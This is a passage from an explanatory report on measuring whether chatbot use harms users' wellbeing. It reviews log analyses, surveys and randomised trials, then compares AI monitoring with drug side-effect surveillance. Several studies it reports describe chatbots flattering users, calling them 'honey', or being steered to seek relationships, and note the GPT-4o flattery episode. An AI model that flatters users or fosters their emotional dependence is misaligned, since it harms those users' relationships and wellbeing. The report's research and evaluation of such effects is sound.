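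Confounding alone can produce a difference in loneliness between heavy and light users. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users have just moved. Half of the movers use the chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of the others. However much they use it, 40% of the movers and 10% of the others are lonely. The 180 heavy users then include 48 lonely people (27%), while the 820 light users include 112 (14%). Comparing movers only with other movers would remove the difference, but the company would have to know who had moved. It would also have to know about divorce, illness, unemployment and anything else that affects both chatbot use and loneliness.

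*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, and that the link was stronger among those who used them more intensely. This pattern doesn't prove that chatbot use lowers wellbeing, because it would also appear if the unhappiest people talked to chatbots the most.

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show whether chatbot use came before the harm. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly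 predict a loss of connection. Both effects could be real, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise caution. The order of events also doesn't rule out confounding, since a divorce could increase someone's chatbot use in March and their loneliness in June.

Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. The study surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, but only 439 of them (37%) answered again about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results to match. The correction relies on assumptions about why people left, which the researchers could not check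 with those who had left.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the question in 2025 with an analysis of real ChatGPT use and a randomised trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues describe the 25 classifiers they used in both. Each classifier labels a conversation "yes", "no" or "unsure" for a given question.

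The classifiers form two tiers. Five broad ones detect signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and possible dependence. The other 20 are narrower: 12 concern what the user writes, such as whether they seek support or express affection; six concern the chatbot's replies, such as whether it calls the user "honey"; and two concern a message and its reply together. Each narrow classifier is attached to one or more of the broad ones and runs only if at least one of those returns "yes". A conversation about a spreadsheet would normally get five negative results, so no narrow classifier would run. If a user described a break-up, the vulnerability classifier would probably return "yes", and the narrow ones attached to it would then run.

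Like the Microsoft cascade, this order saves computing but lowers sensitivity, because a case has to pass both tiers. If each tier caught 90% of true cases and their errors were independent, the two together would catch 81%. The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and they regard the results as describing broad patterns, not precise judgements about individual conversations.

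They made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, an average of 12 per conversation. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, mentions nearly 40 million "interactions". That figure probably refers to classifications rather than conversations.

The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Users joined the heavy-use group on any day they were in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages sent. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often, some more than twice as often. A pop-up survey received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from the comparison group. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, although heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT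 a friend, which only a minority of either group did.

About 400 survey respondents held most of their conversations in English, the only language the researchers analysed. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the labels measure something real, because users described themselves in the survey, although people who answer pop-up surveys may be unusual.

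The researchers then looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. Even among these users, affective use was concentrated in a small group. Most of them rarely triggered most of the classifiers, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

An average can hide a change in such a group. In the following invented example, 1,000 users all have the same number of conversations.

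| | Users | Conversations with signs of dependence, January | Conversations with signs of dependence, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 900 | 2% | 1% |
| The tail | 100 | 20% | 29% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The overall rate is the same in both months, but signs of dependence have become almost 50% more common in the top tenth. An analyst who plotted only the bottom row would miss this rise. Plotting the top tenth separately each month would reveal it, but the analyst would also have to follow the same 100 people, because the top tenth in June may not be the same people as in January.

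OpenAI could follow people in this way because it had linked the labels to user identifiers. For each heavy user with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped down, but a few sloped up. The researchers did not know enough about these users to tell whether the model or a change in their lives had caused the increase.

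### The randomised trial

A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning people to groups at random. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in everything, including unrecorded events such as divorces and house moves. Any difference between the groups at the end must then be due to the assignment or to chance.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. Each participant used one of three versions of the chatbot: text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice with a more expressive manner. Each also had one of three tasks: discussing a personal question every day, such as what they were most grateful for; discussing an impersonal question every day, such as how historical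 events shaped modern technology; or choosing their own topics. The combinations made nine groups of about 109 people.

The trial measured four outcomes by questionnaire:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4;
- socialising with other people, from 0 to 5;
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, which includes distress at being separated from it;
- problematic use, from 1 to 5, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

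The table shows the main results as differences in points on each scale at the end of the trial, adjusted for each person's starting score, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.040* | 0.012 | −0.074* | −0.029* |
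| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.034* | 0.030 | −0.114* | −0.041* |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | 0.032* | −0.012 | −0.058* | −0.030* |
| One standard deviation more daily time | 0.034* | −0.054* | 0.106* | 0.040* |

Impersonal topics did not differ significantly from free choice on any outcome.

These differences are small. The loneliness score is an average over eight questions, so a difference of 0.04 is equivalent to about one person in three choosing an answer one step lower on one question. The largest figure, −0.114 for dependence, is about 16% of the standard deviation of participants' starting scores. The last row gives the difference per standard deviation of daily time, not per minute, so multiplying 0.034 by 60 would greatly overstate the effect of an extra hour.

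Even some of the small differences may be due to chance. The regression behind the table has 981 people but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of separate observations left after fitting the model. That matches five readings per person (4,905) minus the model's nine coefficients. If the regression treated each person's five readings as if they came from five people, it overstated how much information the trial collected, and more of the results could be due to chance than the asterisks indicate.

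Fang and colleagues also fitted a model to the weekly data that accounts for repeated measurements from the same person. In that model, neither the chatbot version nor the task significantly affected any of the four outcomes, although the model could miss an effect that appeared only at the end. In another analysis, which adjusted for many more personal characteristics, the engaging voice was still associated with lower dependence and less problematic use, but not with less loneliness. The evidence that voice reduces loneliness is therefore weak. There is somewhat better evidence that an engaging voice reduces dependence, although many people would expect a warmer chatbot to increase it.

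Adjusting for daily time also causes a problem, because the version of the chatbot affected how long people used it. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day may therefore have been keener to use it than someone who spent ten minutes a day with the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent the same time on different versions means comparing different kinds of people, which randomisation was supposed to prevent.

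### Time spent was not random

In the trial's best-known result, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and were more dependent on it at the end. This result is a correlation, because Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only the chatbot version and the task, and participants decided how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum. It is therefore open to the same objections as a correlation in a company's logs.

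Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes some of the confounding, because it compares people who began equally lonely, but it can't account for what happened during the month. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, the breakup may have made them lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT for longer. The regression would then link longer use to greater loneliness, even if the conversations had helped.

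The link between daily time and loneliness also has the weakest statistical support of the four. It was no longer significant when the analysis adjusted for more characteristics, while the links with less socialising, more dependence and more problematic use remained significant.

The same problem affects the finding that the benefits of voice disappear with longer use. For example, with each additional standard deviation of daily time, socialising in the neutral-voice group was a further 0.055 points lower relative to the text group. People who chose to talk to a neutral voice for 20 minutes a day may have differed from those who chose to type for 20 minutes. Randomly assigning people to 5 or 30 minutes a day would be a much better test, although some would ignore their instructions.

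The trial also lacked a group that used no chatbot. Across all participants, loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both. The trial can show how different ways of using ChatGPT compare, but not whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so any attachment people formed in the first few days became part of their starting score.

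Sixty-one percent of the people recruited dropped out. Anyone who felt worse after talking to the chatbot had a reason to leave, and losing them would make the remaining participants look healthier. The nine groups ended up about the same size, so no version seems to have driven away many more people than the others. But people could still have left different groups for different reasons.

Participants who stayed in the trial used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole study. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. More than 70% had never used a companion chatbot. A harm that requires an hour of use every evening for a year would not have appeared in this trial, and few of its participants resembled the people in the tail of OpenAI's platform data.

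### What the two studies gained from each other

Phang and colleagues explain why they did not rely on platform data alone. ChatGPT did not record information such as users' gender or earlier experience with AI, and OpenAI could not control which version people used in ordinary life. The researchers also thought people should know about, and agree to, any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. They ran a trial with consent, random assignment and standard questionnaires, and used the platform study to observe people behaving naturally, in numbers large enough to include the rare heavy emotional users.

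Random assignment was most clearly useful in exposing a misleading pattern in the usage data. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations on the platform, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones, which could suggest that voice makes people emotional. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to type or talk, Fang and colleagues found the most emotional cues in the text group. The difference on the platform therefore probably came mostly from who chose voice and what they wanted to talk about, which usage data alone could not have shown.

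The trial also provided a second check on the classifiers. Participants who were lonelier at the start generally showed more emotional cues in their conversations. So did those who used ChatGPT for longer, and they also reported more dependence. The classifiers' labels are therefore probably related to how people feel, although one score can't establish how any particular person feels.

In both studies, heavy use of ChatGPT was correlated with signs of dependence. This makes the correlation more credible but adds little evidence that heavy use causes dependence, because people in both studies chose how much to use ChatGPT. If lonely or anxious people tend to talk to it for longer, both studies would find the correlation even if heavy use did not cause dependence.

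### How people use Claude, and how much

Anthropic's wellbeing survey, published in December 2026, covered a longer period. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage records. The questions covered life satisfaction, feeling capable, self-knowledge and relationships.

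Anthropic also measured *intentionality*, or how deliberately people used AI and whether they felt in control of their use. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, reports that more intentional users scored higher on all four measures of wellbeing. The strongest correlation was 0.36, with self-knowledge, which means the two share about 13% of their variation. Minutes of use, active days and number of conversations had no clear link with wellbeing.

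The data don't establish that people should worry about how they use AI instead of how much. A person whose life is going well may find it easier to control their habits, which would be reverse causation. The comparison also favours intentionality because intentionality and wellbeing were both self-reported, so someone in a good mood on the day of the survey might give a higher score to both. Minutes of use came from Anthropic's records, which don't depend on mood.

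Of the four measures, only feeling capable changed significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 points. The fall was about three times as large among people aged 18 to 24. A quarter of the people interviewed in that age group said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of those aged 45 or over. This resembles the invented assistant's harm because each person would hardly notice a change of 0.09 points.

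凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), another Chinese report, concludes that AI is not to blame. The amount people used Claude was unrelated to the fall in confidence, and those who increased their use felt slightly more capable. This is some evidence against a simple effect of time spent using Claude, but it doesn't rule out harm from AI in general. If half an hour a week were enough to make people doubt their abilities, light and heavy users would lose confidence alike. People who felt more capable may also have taken on more ambitious projects and used Claude for them. The survey did not cover people without AI, who may also have lost confidence over the same six months. Over 70% of the people in the first survey did not answer the second, so the 624 who did may not be representative.

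The result seems to conflict with the OpenAI–MIT trial, where longer use was associated with worse outcomes. This may partly be because the studies measured different things. Dependence on a chatbot is closely tied to time spent with it, and someone can be dependent on ChatGPT and still be satisfied with life. Anthropic's participants were also paying customers using the chatbot as they normally would, and many presumably spent long hours using it for work.

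### Trials with other comparisons

Later trials have made larger changes to the chatbot's behaviour, or compared chatbot use with something else. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had only one conversation.

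On a 100-point scale, people with the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with the colder versions. People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. About 89% of the daily users completed the trial, so dropout is a much smaller concern than in the OpenAI–MIT study.

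Sycophancy can affect people's relationships too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of those three weeks, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Companies can already count sycophantic replies in aggregate analyses, and the count is more informative when there is experimental evidence that such replies affect users.

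The results on loneliness are less consistent. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that companion chatbots relieved loneliness. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes a description of the relief as "on par with human interactions". Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, and found no significant overall effect.

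A null result from 183 people doesn't rule out a small harm spread across many users. Without adjusting for earlier scores, which could improve sensitivity, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,570 people in each group. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but the study didn't assign that view at random, so it may not have caused the larger effects.

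### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of ordinary use, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

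Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). They also saw people in person more often and felt more supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. By then, the two-week group also felt more competent, which fits the decline in felt capability among Claude users, although the two studies used different questions. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state, broader wellbeing or time spent working.

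Zhao and colleagues also asked participants what had changed, and about 42% described better social interactions, while a similar share noticed little or no change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking AI. These conversations may be a large part of what people lose when an assistant answers every small question, even if the answers are good.

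The result calls for caution. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had gone without AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depended on it most. In the two-week group, 19% broke the ban. About 86% of that group completed the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for the missing answers, but the adjustment is reliable only if the data they had could account for who left.

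The results also don't show what happens when someone starts using AI. A person who has relied on an assistant for two years may have let friendships lapse, and two weeks would be too short to rebuild them. Zhao and colleagues found a larger fall in loneliness among people with older accounts, which is consistent with a gradual effect. However, people chose when to open an account, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. The amount of daily use made no difference, which matches Anthropic's survey but not the OpenAI–MIT trial.

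An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would matter in a large population. If loneliness follows a bell curve and 10% of people would exceed a certain level of it without AI, about 11.9% would exceed that level with AI. Among the invented assistant's 100 million users, that would be about 1.9 million more people.

OpenAI's emotion classifiers would probably miss most chatbot exchanges that replace conversations with people. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of asking a relative, the request contains no sign of loneliness, and the logs contain no record of the conversation it replaced.

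## How drug side effects are detected, and what carries over to AI

Drug regulators also have to find harms that don't appear in a product's own records. A pharmacy's records show who collected a painkiller but not who later had a heart attack, and most heart attacks in people who take painkillers have other causes. Since the 1960s, regulators have developed *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of medicines after approval to find side effects that trials missed. Several researchers now propose similar monitoring for AI.

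### Why trials miss side effects

Drug companies typically test a new drug on a few thousand people before a regulator approves it. That is usually enough to show that the drug works, but not to reveal a rare side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a case. Even then, doctors would have little reason to blame the drug for a single case.

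Trials also miss small increases in common complaints. Suppose 20% of patients get headaches without the drug and 21% get them with it. A trial would need about 25,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many trials last only months, which is too short to detect harms that build up over years. They also often exclude pregnant women, very old people and people with several illnesses, who may all take the drug later.

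Governments introduced drug safety rules after disasters. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its manufacturer had sold without testing its safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold, and in 1962 it also required companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator.

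### From a report to a decision

Most monitoring begins with a *spontaneous report*, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug caused a medical problem tells the manufacturer or a national agency. In the United States, manufacturers must pass these reports to the FDA, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. The FDA has long kept the reports in a database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). More than 150 countries also send reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs.

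A side effect report records a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and the suspicion may be wrong. For example, someone who gets a rash after starting an antibiotic may have reacted to a new soap. *Neurological Adverse Events Associated with the Use of Janus Kinase Inhibitors* gives the WHO's definition of a signal as reported information on a possible causal relationship between an adverse event and a drug. EU rules also require the information to be strong enough to justify checking.

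The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates this work in the EU. EMA's *GVP Module IX* divides it into four steps:

1. Detection. EMA, national agencies and drug companies search reports, studies and the medical literature for new or changed risks.
2. Validation and confirmation. They check whether the evidence justifies further work. For example, ten reports might turn out to be duplicates of one case, or the drug's label might already mention the event.
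3. Prioritisation, analysis and assessment. A committee of drug safety experts weighs the evidence that the drug is the cause.
4. Recommendation for action. The committee may recommend a new warning, a restriction or withdrawal.

According to EMA, the committee only makes recommendations. The European Commission or the national authorities make the decision, and the company must then carry it out.

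To judge whether a drug caused an event in a single case, assessors ask whether the event began after the patient took the drug, whether it stopped when the patient stopped, whether it returned when they started again, and whether another illness or medicine could explain it. A rash that clears when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it is good evidence that the drug caused it. A heart attack can't provide this kind of evidence, because stopping the drug doesn't undo it. Researchers have begun to use language models for judging cause in single cases, as in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026).

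### Comparing shares of reports

FAERS doesn't show how many people took a drug without any trouble, so analysts can't use it to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Instead, they compare the drug's reports with the reports for other drugs. If an event accounts for a much larger share of this drug's reports, its reporting is *disproportionate*. Suppose that a database holds 100,000 reports:

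| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 230 | 99,770 | N = 100,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of the other reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 0.202% ≈ 14.9.

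The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) does the same with odds, which compare reports of the event with reports of everything else:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (30 / 970) / (200 / 98,800) ≈ 15.3.

The *information component* (IC) compares the number of reports with the number *E* that analysts would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. The event makes up 230 of the 100,000 reports, so the drug's 1,000 reports should include E = 1,000 × 230 / 100,000 = 2.3 of them. *Incretin-Based Drugs for Obesity*, a study of European reports on weight-loss drugs, uses this formula:

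IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5 / 2.8) ≈ 3.4.

An IC of 0 means the count is as expected, and each additional point means twice as many reports, so an IC of 3.4 means about 11 times the expected number. That multiple is lower than the other two ratios partly because the expected count includes the drug's own 30 reports.

The two added halves pull the IC towards zero, an adjustment known as *shrinkage*. It matters most when counts are small. If analysts expected 0.01 reports and received one, the raw ratio would be 100 and its logarithm 6.6. With the added halves, the IC would be only 1.6. In the main example, shrinkage lowers the IC only from 3.7 to 3.4. A large database contains millions of possible pairs of drugs and events, so without shrinkage the highest scores would mostly come from single reports, many of them coincidences or typing errors.

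There is no universally accepted threshold for a signal, as *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* points out, but many studies use these:

| Measure | Usual threshold | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with χ² of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 14.9, with χ² = 338 and 30 reports |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports | Lower end 10.4 |
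| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | Lower end about 2.8 |

The χ² (chi-squared) statistic measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 is roughly significant at the 5% level. The PRR thresholds come from Evans, Waller and Davis, who tested them in 2001 on British reports about 15 new drugs. Of the 481 signals they found, about 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the illness the drug was treating, and 17% needed further investigation. The IC threshold comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* combines all three measures with a fourth that also uses shrinkage, because the simpler ratios are sensitive and the shrunken ones give fewer false alarms when reports are sparse.

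A drug's PRR for one event depends partly on how many reports the drug receives about other events, so a PRR of 14.9 does not mean the drug makes the event 15 times as likely. Suppose 500 of the drug's other reports were about stomach pain, and a new coating prevented it. The same 30 reports would then make up 6% of the drug's total instead of 3%, and the PRR would double to about 30, although no more patients had the event.

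### When the event is already common

Now take an event that makes up 20% of the reports for other drugs and 21% of those for this one. With 1,000 reports for the drug, the PRR is 1.05, the IC is 0.07, and the 95% interval for the ROR runs from 0.91 to 1.24, so none of the three reaches its threshold.

More reports would help only a little. With 100 times as many reports for every drug, the interval for the ROR would narrow to 1.05–1.08, which would technically count as a signal. But the PRR would still be 1.05, and doctors who were 5% more willing to report the event for this drug could produce the same result.

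Spontaneous reports are much better at detecting a large rise in a rare event than a small rise in a common one, even though the small rise can harm far more people. If a drug raised the share of patients with an event from 20% to 21%, there would be 100,000 extra cases among 10 million users. If it instead made an event that normally affects one person in 100,000 fifteen times as common, there would be 1,400 extra cases among the same number of users.

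Rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known example of a drug that raised the risk of a common event. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and many older people took it for arthritis. Heart attacks are common at that age, so when a patient had one, the doctor had little reason to suspect the painkiller, and spontaneous reports did little to establish the risk.

The evidence came mainly from two trials that Merck ran for other reasons. VIGOR, published in November 2000, tested whether rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people. It did, but 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Without a placebo group, the trial couldn't show whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack or naproxen lowered it. The FDA added the finding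 to the drug's label in April 2002, and rofecoxib stayed on sale.

The second trial, APPROVe, tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Its 2,586 participants took either rofecoxib or a placebo. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, so the drug nearly doubled the risk. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after approval. The company initially reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use, which other researchers later disputed.

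In 2005, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* based on the records of 1.4 million painkiller users. They estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors and hospitals had recorded these illnesses, but nobody could tell from a single patient's record whether the drug was the cause.

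### Under-reporting and publicity

Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects were never reported to a regulator. Doctors tend to report events that are serious, unusual or already under suspicion, and they report more often for new drugs. This unevenness can distort the ratios. If doctors reported 6% of every kind of event for every drug, the ratios would stay the same, because the same factor would apply to all four counts in the table.

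Publicity can create a signal or exaggerate one. Suppose a television programme about the drug prompted 20 of the 30 reports in the worked example. Without the programme, the PRR would have been 5.1 instead of 14.9, even though the same number of patients were ill.

In 2007, a company changed the inactive ingredients of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, in New Zealand. The country had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years, but received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months. Tests confirmed that the new tablets contained the right amount of the active ingredient. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009), in *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare*, attributed much of the increase to media coverage, which led people to blame the tablets for common symptoms such as tiredness.

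### Searching health records

*Active surveillance* can start before anyone suspects a drug of causing harm. The FDA built Sentinel after Congress told it in 2007 to create a system that could search the health records of 100 million people. Insurers and hospitals keep their own data, run a program the FDA sends them, and return only the totals. The program might count heart attacks among people who recently started a drug and among similar people who started a different one. Doctors and hospitals record a heart attack whether or not they suspect a drug, so the count doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report a side effect.

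Analysts want to check the totals often, but repeated checks cause false alarms. If they test the accumulating data 50 times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%. Sequential testing sets a stricter limit for each check, so that the chance over the whole period stays at 5%. One common version calculates, whenever the number of cases *c* exceeds the expected number μ,

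LLR = c · ln(c / μ) − (c − μ).

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better an increased risk explains the data than no increase does. Analysts declare a signal when it passes a limit, usually between 3 and 4. Suppose that 10,000 people take rofecoxib, that events occur at the rates in APPROVe, and that the extra risk begins with the first tablets. After one month, analysts would expect 6.5 events and find about 12.5, for an LLR of 2.2. After two months, they would expect 13 and find about 25, for an LLR of 4.3, which is enough for a signal.

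Gailmard and colleagues cite the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a similar American system for vaccines, as evidence that sequential analysis speeds up detection. In its weekly checks, researchers noticed more fever-related seizures among toddlers who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox than among those who received two separate injections. The difference was about one extra seizure per 2,300 doses. In February 2008, the government's vaccine advisers withdrew their preference for the combined vaccine.

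Smaller effects take much longer to find. If a drug raised the risk of heart attacks by 5%, the LLR would typically reach 4 only after about 3,300 expected events. At the rate in APPROVe's placebo group, that would take more than 400,000 patient-years. Sentinel is large enough, so for effects this small, confounding is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. Health records seldom contain reliable information about diet, exercise or smoking, and a slight difference in any of these between the two groups could also produce a 5% rise.

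### How AI usage analysis compares

The table compares both kinds of drug monitoring with a company's analysis of its own chatbot.

| | Spontaneous drug reports | Searches of health records | Analysis of chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people used the product | Unknown, apart from estimates based on sales | Known for patients in the system | Known to the company |
| Outcomes | Events that someone suspects | Diagnoses and treatments | What users happen to type |
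| Comparison group | Reports about other drugs | Patients on another drug or none | Other users, topics or versions |
| Changes to the product | Rare | Rare | Frequent |
| Dose | Milligrams, if the report gives them | Milligrams on the prescription | Messages or minutes, with varying content |
| Who must report | Manufacturers | Data partners answer the FDA's questions | In most places, nobody |
| Who decides | A regulator | A regulator | Mostly the company |

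Exposure is much easier to measure for AI than for drugs. Disproportionality analysis compensates for not knowing how many people took a drug. OpenAI doesn't need it to compare two versions of ChatGPT, because it can calculate the share of each version's conversations that contain a warning sign. Its records are also more exact than a prescription, which doesn't show whether the patient took the tablets. AI companies can also assign versions to users at random and withdraw a harmful one from everyone within hours.

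AI companies are much less able to measure outcomes than drug regulators are. Hospitals record a heart attack because they have to treat it, but nobody has to record that a person has become more isolated or less able to make decisions. A company's logs can include every conversation a user has with its AI, but they show what happened to the user only if the user mentions it. If the user stops logging in, the company can't tell whether they have recovered, died or switched to a competitor.

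The comparison group for a chatbot's users is often users of another chatbot or an earlier version, which creates the same problem as in VIGOR. If users of a new model show more signs of dependence than users of the old one, the new model may be encouraging dependence, or the old one may have been unusually good at discouraging it. Unlike VIGOR, these comparisons may also lack randomly assigned groups.

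A rofecoxib tablet contained the same active substance in 2004 as in 1999, but someone who has used ChatGPT for two years has talked to a series of different models. A harm that built up over those two years may not be due to any single version. However, analysts can compare rates before and after each release, which helps them detect sudden effects, such as the flattery that users noticed within days of the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

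A chatbot's dose is also hard to define. Graham and colleagues could compare people who took more than 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day with people who took less. But half an hour with a chatbot could be spent on a tax question or a conversation about suicide, which may be one reason studies disagree about whether time spent matters. Counting particular behaviours by the chatbot might be a better measure than time. The detectors that Akpinar and colleagues built work on single replies, so a company could count the replies encouraging attachment that each user received in a month. In their trial, Kirk and colleagues controlled the dose directly by setting the strength of the model's relationship-seeking behaviour.

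A drug company can't decide alone that a signal is unimportant, because regulators hold the reports and can search them independently. Most chatbot logs are available only to the company that runs the chatbot, which would lose users or revenue if it found a serious problem.

### Proposals for reporting harm from AI

Many of the proposals start with spontaneous reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes an adverse event reporting system as a critical first step towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on delusions in chatbot users, suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and doctors report side effects. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register open to health professionals, users and relatives. It also argues that chatbots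 should undergo scientific evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

Other proposals would cover AI failures in general. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub, probably under the standards agency NIST, modeled partly on the FDA's system. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports that the Future Society and a Stanford institute also support a federal database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons, including how to handle near misses, from nine reporting systems in other industries.

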